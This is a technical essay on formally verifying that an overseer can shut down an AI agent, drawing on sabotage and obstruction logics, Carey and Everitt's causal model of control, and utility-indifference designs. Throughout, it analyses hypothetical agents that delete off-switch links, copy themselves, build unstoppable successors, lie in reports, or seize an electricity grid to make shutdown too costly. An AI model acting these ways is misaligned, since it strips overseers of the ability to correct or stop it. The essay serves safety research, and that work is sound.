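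The table assumes that the overseer can see which links are left. Gierasimczuk and Thoft also study players with limited information, and describe a runner who has a winning strategy but doesn't know it, because the runner sees only how many links leave the current node. Similarly, an overseer in Ready who can't inspect the power switches can't tell whether two of them work or only one, and shutdown is certain only if two work.

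### What it costs to check for deletions

The drawback of the larger model is its size. Each link the agent can delete doubles the number of possible sets, so forty such links give about a trillion sets for each position. The model checker's running time grows in proportion.

Sabotage modal logic avoids writing out the larger model. Its formulas describe moves and deletions on the original graph. ◇φ means that the runner can move to some node where φ is true, and ■φ means that φ will be true at the runner's present node whichever link the demon deletes. If g marks the target, the runner can win within n moves when ρₙ is true, where

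ρ₀ = g and ρₙ₊₁ = g ∨ ◇■ρₙ.

In the four-link example, ρ₂ is true in Ready, so the overseer can win in two moves. But ■ρ₂ is false there, so the overseer can't be sure of winning if the agent first gets a free deletion.

The shorter notation doesn't make the problem easier. Löding and Rohde (2003) showed that model checking for this logic is PSPACE-complete, a result that Catta and colleagues cite alongside their own. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and every known algorithm for them takes exponential time in the worst case.

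Obstruction logic, which dates from 2023, makes the demon weaker. The demon can disable links that leave the opponent's present node, up to a fixed total weight, but they all come back after the opponent's next move. A model checker therefore doesn't have to track past damage, and it can check formulas in polynomial time. *Probabilistic Obstruction Temporal Logic* (Leneutre, Malvone and Ortiz, 2025) adds probabilities and keeps the polynomial bound. *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (Cortes, Leneutre and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks, which makes model checking PSPACE-complete, as it is for standard timed logics without a demon.

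These logics suit an agent that can briefly jam a switch, for example by flooding a network connection. Catta and colleagues' Strategic Deconstruction Logic better suits an agent that can destroy the switch, because deletions in that logic are permanent. Catta and colleagues also define a logic for a player who adds links, called the angel, and a third in which the angel and the demon act at the same time.

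| Logic | Changes to the graph | Model checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage modal logic | demon permanently deletes one link at a time | PSPACE-complete |
| Obstruction logic | demon disables links for one turn | polynomial time |
| Probabilistic obstruction logic | the same, with chance | polynomial time |
| Timed obstruction logic | the same, with clocks | PSPACE-complete |
| Strategic Deconstruction Logic | demon permanently deletes links, up to a cost per turn | PSPACE-complete |
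| Strategic Update Logic | demon deletes links and angel adds them | solvable in exponential memory (EXPSPACE) |

In Catta and colleagues' logics, the demon may not remove the last link out of a state, because every state must have a next step. If the only link out of Authorised led to Off, the demon could not remove it, and the check would wrongly classify the overseer as safe. Designers can fix this by giving every state a loop back to itself, which represents being stuck.

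### Who can restore a deleted link

If the model includes the agent's deletions and nothing can reverse them, the availability check finds the danger. The agent can delete both links from Authorised to Off while the overseer waits, which produces a reachable state with no path to Off. (If the agent could delete only one link in total, AG EF Off would remain true, and rightly so, since one link would be left at each stage.)

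If the agent can now use its turn either to delete a link or to restore one, every state again has a path to Off, on which the agent restores whatever is missing and the overseer then moves. AG EF Off is therefore true, but the agent can still defeat the overseer by never restoring anything. This is the same problem as in the Bypassed state and, as before, checking enforceability reveals it.

Catta and colleagues give an example of the limits of adding options. A user who types a wrong password gets stuck in an error state, and the angel adds a link back to the login page. The link ensures that the user can always leave the error state, but the angel can't make the user follow it. Similarly, an agent that has the means to repair its off switch may not repair it.

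Suppose instead that a separate maintenance crew restores the missing link after each of the agent's deletions. All four links are then in place whenever the overseer has to choose, so the overseer can wait as long as it likes and still force shutdown. This holds only if the crew keeps pace with the damage and the agent cannot interfere with the crew.

| What the model contains | AG EF Off | AG ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F Off |
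| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletions that nobody can undo | false | false |
| Deletions that only the agent can undo | true | false |
| Deletions that a crew always undoes | true | true |
| No deletions | true | true |

The last row is the most worrying if the real agent can delete links after all. Both formulas are true of the undamaged graph and both proofs remain valid, but the overseer may lose after waiting a single round. The designers could not detect this problem from the model checker's output, because the checker analyzes only the model and not the machine itself.

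Designers can lower this risk by listing more of the steps an agent might conceivably take, including ones they believe it can't. This makes the enforceability check harder to pass, which is the right direction to err in. But designers can only list steps they have thought of.

### Shutdown paths that exist only in the model

A model can also contain steps that the real system lacks. Real systems usually have too many states to check one by one, so engineers build an abstraction in which each state stands for a group of real states. They usually add a step from one group to another if at least one real state in the first has a step to a real state in the second. The abstraction then contains every run of the real system and perhaps some extra ones, so engineers call it an over-approximation.

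The abstraction's extra runs don't invalidate a proof that a formula holds on all runs. But availability requires that some path to shutdown exists, and the only such path in the abstraction may be one that the real system lacks.

Suppose an agent sometimes enters a maintenance mode. The overseer can switch the agent off from this mode if the power relay is connected, but nobody can if it is disconnected. In the real system, the agent always disconnects the relay when it enters this mode and never reconnects it. An abstraction that merges the connected and disconnected versions into one state, Maintenance, will have a step from Maintenance to Off because the connected version has one. AG EF Off is then true in the abstraction and false in the real system. Engineers call the abstract path through Maintenance to Off spurious because the real system cannot follow it.

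One remedy is to distinguish possible steps from guaranteed steps. A possible step from one group of states to another exists if at least one real state in the first group has a step into the second. A guaranteed step exists only if every real state in the first group has one. The checker uses possible steps to find the groups that the system might reach, then looks for a path of guaranteed steps from each of them to Off.

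If this check succeeds, the real system has availability. Every reachable real state belongs to a group that the checker considered, and the system can follow the guaranteed steps from that state to Off. In the maintenance example, no guaranteed step leads from Maintenance to Off, so the check correctly fails.

To check enforceability, the model should likewise include every step the agent might be able to take, but only the overseer steps that are certain to work. Including a button that was designed but never wired up overstates the overseer's power, as does omitting a deletion the agent could make.

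### Copies, successors and modified agents

Deleting links does not change the list of nodes, but an agent that can write and run software can also create new systems. The designers then have to decide what Off means. If it means only that the original program has stopped, both formulas can be true while a copy of the agent keeps running elsewhere. Obedience requires the agent and all its subagents to shut down, so Off should be a state where all of them have stopped.

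Suppose each press of the button stops one running copy of the agent, and after each of the overseer's turns the agent either works or makes one more copy. AG EF Off is true because the agent might stop copying itself, and repeated presses would then stop every copy. But the overseer can force Off only while there is a single copy. Once there are two, the agent can keep replacing each copy the overseer stops. As with the links, the overseer can force Off by acting at once but may lose that ability by waiting one round. A master switch that stopped all copies together would restore enforceability, provided every copy stayed within its reach.

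An agent might build a successor with different goals even if it has no wish to avoid shutdown, because an agent that is indifferent to its own shutdown can be equally indifferent to whether its successors stop. The overseer would therefore want to examine each new system before it runs.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, includes successors in his definition of corrigibility for agents that act over many rounds. The agent must shut down on request. It must not disable, hide or press the switch, or do anything that leaves the overseer with less expected control than if it had done nothing. This last rule also covers gradual damage, such as deleting a spare link while others remain. Every subagent the agent creates must meet the same conditions, including this one.

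In Nayebi's design, every subagent inherits the utility functions of the agent that created it. But an attacker could overwrite these functions, and Nayebi proves that no program can correctly decide, for every modified agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves it for all programs. For any program P, Nayebi constructs an agent that takes a forbidden action if P halts and otherwise does nothing. This agent violates corrigibility at some point if and only if P halts. A perfect test for corrigibility would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

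One of the two kinds of error is easier to detect than the other. A verifier that simulated the agent's possible runs for longer and longer would eventually find any violation. If there is no violation, the search would continue forever without confirming that.

The theorem is about arbitrary programs with no limit on time or memory, so it doesn't conflict with the fast checks for AG EF Off, which work on finite models. Any real computer is also finite, but a machine with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible memory states, far too many to search exhaustively.

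Undecidability also doesn't prevent an overseer from verifying particular successors. The overseer could refuse to run any new system that doesn't come with a proof of corrigibility, since a finished proof can be checked mechanically. This rule would reject some safe systems for which nobody has found a proof, but an overseer can tolerate such mistakes. Nayebi mentions restricting the class of agents as one way around his theorem, but thinks people are unlikely to do it. That may be true of the industry, though a single overseer could adopt the rule for a single deployment. The proof would still be about a model of the successor, which may not cover everything the real system can do.

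Nayebi prefers to limit the time instead. He considers whether an agent has zero probability of violating corrigibility within H steps, and claims that a randomised program can decide this in polynomial time. He assumes that the program can simulate the agent and its environment, and that H is at most polynomial in the length of their description (and in the settings of a privacy mechanism that adds noise to each answer). The program runs many simulations, estimates the proportion with a violation, and declares the agent safe if the estimate is below one quarter.

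This test is weaker than the claim. An agent that violates corrigibility in one run out of a hundred would usually pass, because its estimated probability of violation would be close to 1%, but the true probability is not zero. There is also reason to doubt that a fast exact test exists. An agent could choose random truth values for the variables in a logical formula and violate corrigibility only if those values made the formula true. Its probability of violation would be zero exactly when the formula had no solution, so a fast exact test would also solve the satisfiability problem quickly, which few computer scientists believe is possible.

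The method works when the agent and environment are deterministic, and it can distinguish agents that never violate corrigibility from those that violate it in most runs. Detecting rarer violations requires many more simulations. Even without the privacy noise, the verifier needs about three million runs with no violations to be 95% confident that the probability of a violation is below one in a million. An agent that first deletes a link at step H + 1 will pass no matter how many runs the verifier collects.

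## Agents that influence the overseer

In the three-state system without the bypass step, the overseer can shut the agent down after any piece of work. The formulas AG EF Off and AG ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F Off remain true even if the agent's reports are so reassuring that the overseer always waits, because the table still contains the press step.

The transition system doesn't represent what causes the overseer to press the shutdown button or wait, so an overseer who waits because the work is good looks the same in it as one who waits because the agent has misled them.

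### A request with causes

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe shutdown with a causal model in which the agent can affect the overseer's request. It has five main variables, in this order:

1. D₁ is what the agent does before the overseer decides whether to request shutdown.
2. H is the overseer's request, where H = 0 means "shut down".
3. D₂ is what the agent does after the request.
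4. S records whether the agent is still running, where S = 0 means that it and all its subagents have shut down.
5. U is the overseer's utility.

The agent's policy contains a rule for each of its two decisions. The other variables are fixed functions of earlier variables and chance. Because S is separate from D₂, the model can represent an agent that tries to comply but has already built subagents that won't stop, or a switch that cuts the power whatever the agent decides. For a longer interaction, the model applies at each moment in turn, with D₁ standing for everything the agent has done so far.

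Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping a person talking. The person is the overseer, and has an equal chance of gaining from the conversation (l = 1) or losing by it (l = 0). The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the person. Without manipulation, the person asks for what is good for them, so h = l. Manipulation reverses the request, so h = 1 − l. The chatbot then decides whether to keep running (s = 1) or stop (s = 0), and the person's utility is

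u = s(2l − 1).

This is +1 if the chatbot keeps running and the person gains, −1 if it keeps running and the person loses, and 0 if it stops. The table gives the results of four policies.

| Policy | Person gains by talking (l = 1) | Person loses by talking (l = 0) | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respect and obey | asks to continue, chatbot runs: +1 | asks to stop, chatbot stops: 0 | +1/2 |
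| Manipulate and obey | asks to stop, chatbot stops: 0 | asks to continue, chatbot runs: −1 | −1/2 |
| Manipulate and invert | asks to stop, chatbot runs: +1 | asks to continue, chatbot stops: 0 | +1/2 |
| Respect and invert | asks to continue, chatbot stops: 0 | asks to stop, chatbot runs: −1 | −1/2 |

The chatbot that manipulates and obeys has a working off switch and follows every request, so an inspector who compared the requests it received with its responses would find no fault. But the user would be better off without it, because it keeps running only when the conversation is harmful.

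The chatbot that manipulates and inverts serves the person as well as the honest one does. It can take into account that it has reversed the request, work out what the person needs, and do that. But the person has lost control, since the chatbot always does the opposite of what they ask.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define three conditions that together rule out both kinds of manipulation in the example. U_off is the utility the overseer would get if the agent shut down, and x is the information on which the overseer bases the request.

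Obedience means that P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where do(H = 0) sets the request to "shut down" regardless of what would normally have caused it. The intervention matters because an agent could make sure that the overseer never asks. Such an agent would never disobey an actual request, but it might ignore one if it came.

The overseer is **vigilant** if it requests shutdown (H = 0) whenever, given x, letting the agent continue is expected to be worse than shutting it down (E[U | x] < E[U_off | x]). Extra requests are allowed, so an overseer who always requests shutdown is vigilant. The agent's policy must ensure that the overseer is vigilant with probability 1. An agent that is merely indifferent to the request may fail this condition, because it has no reason to keep the overseer informed.

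**Caution:** E[U_off] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down has non-negative expected value for the overseer.

An agent that meets all three conditions is "shutdown instructable". In the chatbot example, every policy is cautious, because stopping always gives 0. The policy of manipulating the person and obeying their instruction fails only vigilance, because when l = 0 the person asks to continue even though stopping would be better. The policy of manipulating the person and inverting their instruction fails only obedience. It passes vigilance because E[U | x] depends on what the agent will actually do, and this agent will stop whenever stopping is better.

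Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent always has non-negative expected utility for the overseer. The proof compares E[U | x] with E[U_off | x] for each x that can occur. Suppose that continuing looked worse than shutdown. A vigilant overseer would request shutdown and an obedient agent would comply, so the overseer would get the shutdown value. In every other case, the agent's actual behaviour is expected to be at least as good as shutdown. Averaging over x gives

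E[U] ≥ E[U_off] ≥ 0,

where the last step is caution.

This guarantee is modest, since an agent can meet it by shutting down immediately. It also depends on where the designers set zero. Carey and Everitt treat zero as a neutral level, and a natural choice is how well off the overseer would be without the agent.

### Making shutdown too costly to request

An agent can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, it might take over an electricity network, dismantle the manual controls, and divert some of the power to its own projects. The overseer's utility would then be −4 if the agent kept running and −10 if it stopped, because stopping it would cause a blackout.

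A vigilant overseer leaves this agent running because −4 is better than −10. The agent would obey a shutdown request, so it meets the first two conditions. But the overseer is worse off than at the neutral level of zero, and the threat of a blackout prevents shutdown as effectively as a disconnected switch would. Caution rules out this agent because E[U_off] is −10. Checking availability or enforceability would not reveal the problem, since both formulas depend only on whether the system can reach Off, not on what happens to the overseer there.

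Carey and Everitt describe a cautious agent as one that can always shut down without disutility, but their formula only requires this on average. Suppose the agent dismantles the controls in half of all cases, making shutdown worth −10, and in the other half does something so useful beforehand that shutdown is worth +10. The average is zero, so the agent counts as cautious, although half the time the overseer faces the same threat as before.

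Designers could fix this by requiring E[U_off | x] ≥ 0 for every x that can occur. The same proof then shows that the agent's expected utility is non-negative in each situation, not only on average.

### When the overseer's wishes change

The chatbot that manipulates and inverts gives the person good results. One objection is that the person still loses something, because the arrangement works only while their wishes stay the same. Carey and Everitt develop this objection from Alexander Turner's suggestion that we want corrigible agents because they don't obstruct us if we change our minds.

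To test for this, we keep the agent's policy fixed and change both the overseer's utility function and how the overseer makes requests. The policy is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if, after each one, it is at least as good for the overseer as shutdown (E[U] ≥ E[U_off]).

Suppose the person comes to care only about the chatbot doing as they ask, with utility +1 when it does and −1 when it doesn't. Manipulating and inverting now gives −1 every time. A chatbot that always stopped would match the request half the time and average 0, so the manipulative policy is worse than shutdown and therefore obstructive. Respecting and obeying gives +1.

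Michael Dennis conjectured that corrigibility might be the only way to avoid obstruction. Carey and Everitt partly confirm this by proving that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for all changes that preserve vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if the overseer remains vigilant in every case where they were vigilant before.

The proof in one direction reuses the earlier argument. Changing the overseer's wishes doesn't affect what the agent does when we set the request to "shut down", so the agent remains obedient. Since we also assume the overseer remains vigilant, E[U] ≥ E[U_off].

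For the other direction, Carey and Everitt construct a change that makes a faulty policy do worse than shutdown. If the policy would disobey in some situation, they have the overseer request shutdown there and attach a large enough penalty to running after a request. If the policy leaves the overseer non-vigilant, they attach the penalty to running in the situations where the overseer should have requested shutdown.

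The restriction to changes that preserve vigilance excludes some realistic cases. For example, the person's needs might reverse, so that they lose when l = 1 and gain when l = 0, but they might keep making requests out of habit. The honest chatbot would then run only when the conversation is harmful, giving an expected utility of −1/2. The theorem doesn't cover this change or one in which the overseer starts paying less attention. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem and still serve a distracted or confused overseer badly.

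The theorem also omits caution. The agent running the electricity network is non-obstructive, because −4 is better than −10.

Carey and Everitt call a policy "shutdown aligned" if the agent shuts down whenever continuing would be worse given the overseer's information, whether or not the overseer asks it to. Such an agent has the advantage of not needing constant supervision. But the chatbot that manipulates and inverts is shutdown aligned, so shutdown alignment doesn't prevent obstruction.

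This chatbot succeeds only because it can infer exactly what the person needs. Carey and Everitt also consider cautious agents that control their own shutdown, don't always shut down, and can never be sure that shutdown is wrong when the overseer has requested it or isn't vigilant. They prove that such an agent can be shutdown aligned only if it keeps the overseer vigilant and obeys any shutdown requests.

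### Knowing how to shut down, and when

Vigilance depends on what the overseer knows, which ordinary ATL doesn't represent. In the earlier example of a panel with a live button and a dead one, the overseer knows that pressing one of them would shut the agent down but doesn't know which.

The overseer here has de dicto knowledge, meaning they know that some winning strategy exists. They lack de re knowledge because there is no particular strategy that they know will win. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) shows how to express both as versions of ATL, alongside a basic version that ignores whether players know that they can win. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) concludes that players should ideally have de re knowledge, because de dicto knowledge may not enable them to act.

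In *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2016) use a version of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ that means the players in A "can identify and execute" a winning strategy. The strategy must choose the same action in states that a player can't tell apart, and it must succeed from every state the player considers possible. No fixed choice of button on the panel meets the second requirement. Jamroga and colleagues interpret the full-information version as what players might achieve if they could make "lucky guesses along the way".

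Adding an operator for knowledge to ordinary ATL doesn't solve the problem. In an example by Gierasimczuk and Thoft, the demon knows that the runner is at one of two nodes and has to cut the link from the correct one. Under the ordinary rules for strategies, the demon counts as knowing that it can win because it has a winning move in each case, even though it doesn't know which node the runner is at and has to guess.

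The backward search is also unreliable for these stricter versions. Jamroga and colleagues show that it can give both false positives and false negatives if we simply require the same action in indistinguishable states at each step. Solving the problem exactly is at least as hard as satisfiability, even for players without memory. The full-information check is still useful for finding failures, because an overseer who can't force shutdown with full information can't force it with less.

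The overseer can also know how to shut the agent down without knowing when to do it. Suppose Ready has two versions, one where the agent's next piece of work is safe and one where it is harmful, and the agent sends the same report in both. The overseer knows that pressing the button will always work, so shutdown is enforceable even in the strict sense. But the overseer can't tell the two versions apart, so they can only stop the harmful work by giving up the safe work too.

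Designers could add a requirement that the overseer know about harm. Kφ is true in a state if φ is true in every state that the overseer can't distinguish from it, so AG (harm → K harm) requires the overseer to know whenever the next piece of work is harmful. The agent with the uninformative reports fails this requirement, but would meet it if its reports distinguished the two versions. The requirement doesn't guarantee vigilance, because an overseer might know about the harm and not act.

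An overseer who can't get this information can treat its absence as a warning. Jamroga and colleagues describe a coercer who wants a voter to choose a certain candidate but can't see the vote. The voter can provide or withhold proof of the vote. The coercer punishes the voter unless shown proof of a vote for that candidate, so the voter can't disobey without being punished. An overseer could similarly press the button unless the agent provides evidence that its next piece of work is safe. This meets the definition of vigilance if the agent can't fake the evidence, but the overseer would lose a lot of good work from an agent whose safety is hard to demonstrate.

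### Manipulation as behaviour and as intent

The 2015 definition of corrigibility requires an agent not to attempt to manipulate or deceive its overseer. An attempt involves intent, whereas Carey and Everitt define their conditions by the agent's behaviour and its consequences. They argue that this makes the conditions easier to test, because a tester doesn't have to examine the agent's internals or assume it maximises a utility function.

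The two approaches can disagree about the same agent. Suppose a chatbot has learned to be such pleasant company that people stop noticing it is bad for them. It has no representation of shutdown, so it does not try to manipulate anyone into leaving it on, but it fails to ensure vigilance. Another agent might lie to avoid shutdown but fail because its overseer checks every claim. This agent can meet all three behavioural conditions but violates the 2015 definition.

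The behavioural approach seems better suited to the first case, because the harm to the overseer is the same whatever the chatbot intended. It is less satisfactory in the second because, as Carey and Everitt acknowledge, shutdown instructability depends on both the agent and the particular human, so the lying agent could lose it as soon as a more trusting overseer took over. Evidence that the agent tries to deceive people would help predict this, but the behavioural conditions do not cover failed attempts.

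The conditions also permit some successful manipulation. Carey and Everitt note that an agent could influence the overseer's mood, preferences, or instructions about matters other than shutdown if it did enough good to compensate. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating the overseer into giving it more computing power. A vigilant overseer wouldn't have to shut it down, because letting it continue would be better on balance. An agent could also manipulate the overseer into being vigilant.

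Carey and Everitt claim that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. This seems too strong. Suppose that one job in ten has a hidden fault and costs the overseer 5, while each of the others is worth 1. If the agent reports faults honestly, the overseer stops the faulty jobs and gains 0.9 per job on average. If the agent always reports that there is no fault, the overseer's expected gain from letting a job continue is

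0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4.

Because this is better than the 0 from shutdown, a vigilant overseer can let every job continue. The agent is obedient and cautious, so it meets all three conditions. But it has avoided shutdown in a tenth of cases by lying, which lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.5 per job.

If three jobs in ten were faulty, the expected gain would be 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8, and a vigilant overseer would have to stop every job. An overseer who believed the reports wouldn't stop them, so the agent would fail the vigilance condition. The definition therefore prohibits this kind of lie only when the hidden risk is large enough to make continuing worse than shutdown.

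The advantage in testing is also smaller than it first appears. Testers can check obedience by making requests, as long as they know what counts as shutdown. But vigilance and caution depend on the overseer's true utility function, which testers rarely know. Carey and Everitt point out that designers who knew this function could build an agent to maximise it, leaving much less need for shutdown requests. Testers could use an estimate of the function, but corrigibility is supposed to protect the overseer when designers misjudge what the overseer values.

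## Utility indifference and the shutdown path

An agent that maximises expected utility can have a reason to mislead its overseer even if misleading makes its work worse. Suppose the agent reports on its progress, and the overseer then decides whether to press the shutdown button. After an honest report, continuing is worth 10 to the agent, and the overseer presses with probability 0.4. After a misleading report, continuing is worth only 9, but the probability of a press falls to 0.1. Shutdown is worth 0 in both cases. The expected values are

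honest: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

misleading: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1

so the agent misleads.

The obvious remedy is to make shutdown worth more. If shutdown is worth c, the honest report gives 6 + 0.4c and the misleading one gives 8.1 + 0.1c, so honesty is better when c is above 7. But if c is too high, the agent has a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose it can also do something alarming, after which continuing is worth 9 and the overseer presses with probability 0.9. This gives 0.9 + 0.9c, which beats the honest report when c is above 10.2. The first two theorems of Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent will sacrifice some utility to prevent the press if the value of shutdown is too low, and to cause it if the value is too high.

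Any value between 7 and 10.2 works in this example, but the range narrows as manipulation reduces the agent's payoff by less. If misleading and alarming the overseer each reduce it by 0.1 instead of 1, the range is only 9.7 to 10.02. Only 10, the agent's payoff from continuing, is safe however small these reductions become. Designers rarely know this payoff in advance, and it changes when, for example, the agent wins a lottery and has more to lose from shutdown.

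### From a detonator to a button

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed a self-adjusting correction. He imagined an AI surrounded by explosives, with a guard ready to detonate them at the first sign of defection. An ordinary AI that planned to defect would first have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. An AI that valued being blown up as highly as defecting successfully would probably skip this step because the plan is simpler without it, so the explosives would still work. The correction is meant only to keep the guard's defence intact, and does nothing to stop the AI from defecting.

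Armstrong's method uses a chance event X that will almost certainly set off the explosives if it happens. In worlds where X happens, the method corrects the AI's utility by subtracting the average utility of worlds with the same history where X happens and adding the average of those where it doesn't. After this correction, the average utility is the same whether or not X happens, and Armstrong proves that the probability of X makes no difference to what the AI does beforehand. The designers don't need to understand the original utility function to apply the correction.

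Armstrong preferred X to be something like a quantum measurement, so that its probability would stay fixed. Soares and colleagues applied the idea to an overseer's decision to press a button, which the agent can influence. They also gave the agent a second utility function, U_S, which rewards shutting down. With a₁ for what the agent does before the overseer decides, the corrected utility is

U = U_N if the overseer doesn't press

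U = U_S + f(a₁) if the overseer presses

where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first term of f gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press, which removes its reason to prevent one. The second term subtracts the utility it expects from U_S, which removes its reason to cause one.

Once the overseer has pressed the shutdown button, f is a constant, because it depends only on what the agent did earlier. Adding a constant doesn't change which action is best, so the agent takes the action that is best under U_S, which is to shut down (Theorem 3).

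Before the press, the agent has to choose a₁. If the overseer doesn't press, the expected value of a₁ is E[U_N | no press; a₁] by definition. If the overseer does press, it is

E[U_S | press; a₁] + E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁],

which comes to the same thing. Since the two cases have equal value, their probabilities don't matter. The agent prefers whichever action has the higher normal utility given no press (Theorem 4). In other words, it behaves exactly like an agent that maximises U_N and is certain that nobody will press the button (Theorem 5).

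In the example, f is 10 after an honest report and 9 after a misleading one. The honest report is now worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10, and the misleading one 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 9 = 9. The agent reports honestly, and would do so even if lying reduced the probability of a press to one in a billion.

### What indifference leaves open

The agent is honest here only because lying lowers its utility by 1. If a misleading report made the work slightly easier, so that continuing had a utility of 10.1, the agent would mislead the overseer. Indifference removes the agent's reason to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to keep the overseer informed.

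The agent also has no incentive to make its successors stoppable. Suppose it needs to build a second system, and continuing is worth 9.9 if that system is stoppable and 10 if it isn't. Let U_S be 0 if everything stops after a press and −100 if anything keeps running.

| Successor | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | f | Corrected value after a press |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stoppable | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
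| Unstoppable | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |

The agent builds the unstoppable successor. U_S assigns this choice a large penalty, but f rises by enough to cancel it. By Theorem 6, this happens however small the saving and however large the penalty. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines halt when someone presses the button.

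The same reasoning applies to the agent's own code. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, points out that a self-modifying agent of this kind would not bother to keep its shutdown function. Losing the function would be disastrous if the overseer pressed the shutdown button, but the agent's compensation would grow to offset the loss.

This failure is hard to repair because it follows from one of the designers' own requirements. They wanted the agent to behave like a U_N maximiser until the button was pressed, and a U_N maximiser would save the 0.1. They also wanted it to build only successors that obey. Soares and colleagues conclude that these requirements conflict, and that someone has to specify how much of its resources an agent should use to stay stoppable. Setting no limit would be a poor answer, since the agent might then use up valuable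 resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

A third failure involves luck. Suppose the agent will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can simply watch the coin, or build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Watching is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected normal utility given no press is therefore 10, and the correction gives the agent the same amount after tails. Building the arm has an expected utility of 10, so the agent builds it, and half the time it shuts down for no reason the overseer would recognise.

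The agent has a harmful incentive to get itself shut down after bad news and to prevent shutdown after good news. If it can't reach its own shutdown button, it could commit itself to doing something destructive after any disappointing result, so that the overseer presses the button. If it knew that the overseer would shut it down after a result it considered excellent, it would have an incentive to change the overseer.

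Armstrong's 2010 correction compares only worlds with the same history, so it treats the coin differently. If the coin lands before the press, then after tails the correction compares a press with no press, and both are worth 0. The arm then provides no gain, provided it sometimes fails. If the arm always works, there are no worlds with tails and no press, so the correction requires dividing zero by zero. Armstrong had warned of this, and it was another reason he preferred a quantum measurement.

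### Causal indifference

One could try to make the agent indifferent to the probability of a press by giving the two utility functions fixed weights, for example 0.75 for U_N given no press and 0.25 for U_S given a press. Arbital shows that the agent can still exploit the condition "given no press". Suppose an asteroid is 99% likely to strike the Earth. The agent can commit to pressing the button if the asteroid strikes. No future without a press then includes a strike, so the term with weight 0.75 has a high value, even though the asteroid is as likely to strike as before.

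Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to a 2016 post by Jessica Taylor, replaces the condition with an intervention. The agent maximises

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)].

The agent looks for a policy that does well in two hypothetical cases, in which something outside its control sets the button to "not pressed" or to "pressed". Nothing the agent does can affect either setting, so it has no reason to influence the press. But it does have a reason to prepare for a press, because U_S now counts without any compensation.

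The table compares the two methods on the examples so far. U_S is again 0 if everything stops after a press and −100 if anything keeps running.

| Options | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest report, or a lie that costs 1 | 10 or 9 | 10 or 9 |
| Stoppable successor, or an unstoppable one that saves 0.1 | 9.9 or 10 | 9.9 or −90 |
| Watch the coin, or build the arm | 5 or 10 | 5 or 5 |
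| Honest report, or a lie that gains 0.1 | 10 or 10.1 | 10 or 10.1 |

Causal indifference fixes the problems in the second and third rows. The unstoppable successor is worth 10 − 100 = −90, so the agent gives up the 0.1. Setting the button to "not pressed" gives the agent no information about the coin, so the arm is worth no more than watching, and less if building it loses any utility.

Utility indifference does not fix the problem in the last row. Carey and Everitt construct such a case, where an agent earns a small bonus for manipulating a person, who may then fail to ask for a shutdown they would prefer. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the person, and both shut down whenever asked.

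Arbital raises a different doubt about the method. The agent treats the press as unconnected to its usual causes, so it ignores real correlations between the press and everything else, and may plan for situations that almost never occur. For example, if an overseer presses mainly during fires, the agent would still prepare for a press on an average day with no fire, and so might prepare too little for the shutdowns it will actually face. The article presents this only as a suspicion.

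### Where a proof of availability helps

Carey and Everitt's Proposition 16 gives four conditions under which utility indifference produces an agent that obeys, keeps the overseer vigilant and is cautious. The agent makes one decision before the overseer's request and another after it. Its first decision is the one that is best for its normal goal, given that the overseer lets it continue. The conditions are:

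1. Every first decision that is best in this sense keeps the overseer vigilant, so that the overseer asks for shutdown whenever continuing looks worse.
2. After every such first decision, the agent still has some way of behaving that ends in shutdown whenever the overseer asks for it.
3. Whatever the agent's policy, the overseer has some chance of asking for shutdown and some chance of not asking.
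4. Whatever the agent's policy, shutdown has non-negative expected value for the overseer.

The designers then have to set a large enough penalty for continuing after a request. Suppose the agent's normal utility always lies between −10 and 10, and any policy that ever ignores a request does so with a probability of at least one in a thousand. Ignoring requests can gain the agent at most 20, so with a penalty above 20,000, the expected penalty exceeds any possible gain. The model has finitely many policies, so some penalty is large enough for all of them. The penalty ensures obedience only to requests that have some chance of occurring under the agent's policy.

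The second condition, availability, requires only that the agent can still stop itself and its subagents, so an agent that always shut down at its second decision would satisfy it. A model checker can help to establish this, but AG EF Off can hold even when shutdown depends on luck or on the cooperation of successors. The designers should therefore treat chance and successors as opponents and check that ⟨⟨agent, overseer⟩⟩F Off holds in every reachable state. Off again means that every subagent has stopped, and the agent must know enough to carry out the strategy.

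If this check succeeds, it covers every first decision the agent could make, including ones it would never choose. If the agent can build a successor in the model that nobody can stop, the check fails. This is the right result for a utility-indifferent agent, since by Theorem 6 it will build that successor to save 0.1.

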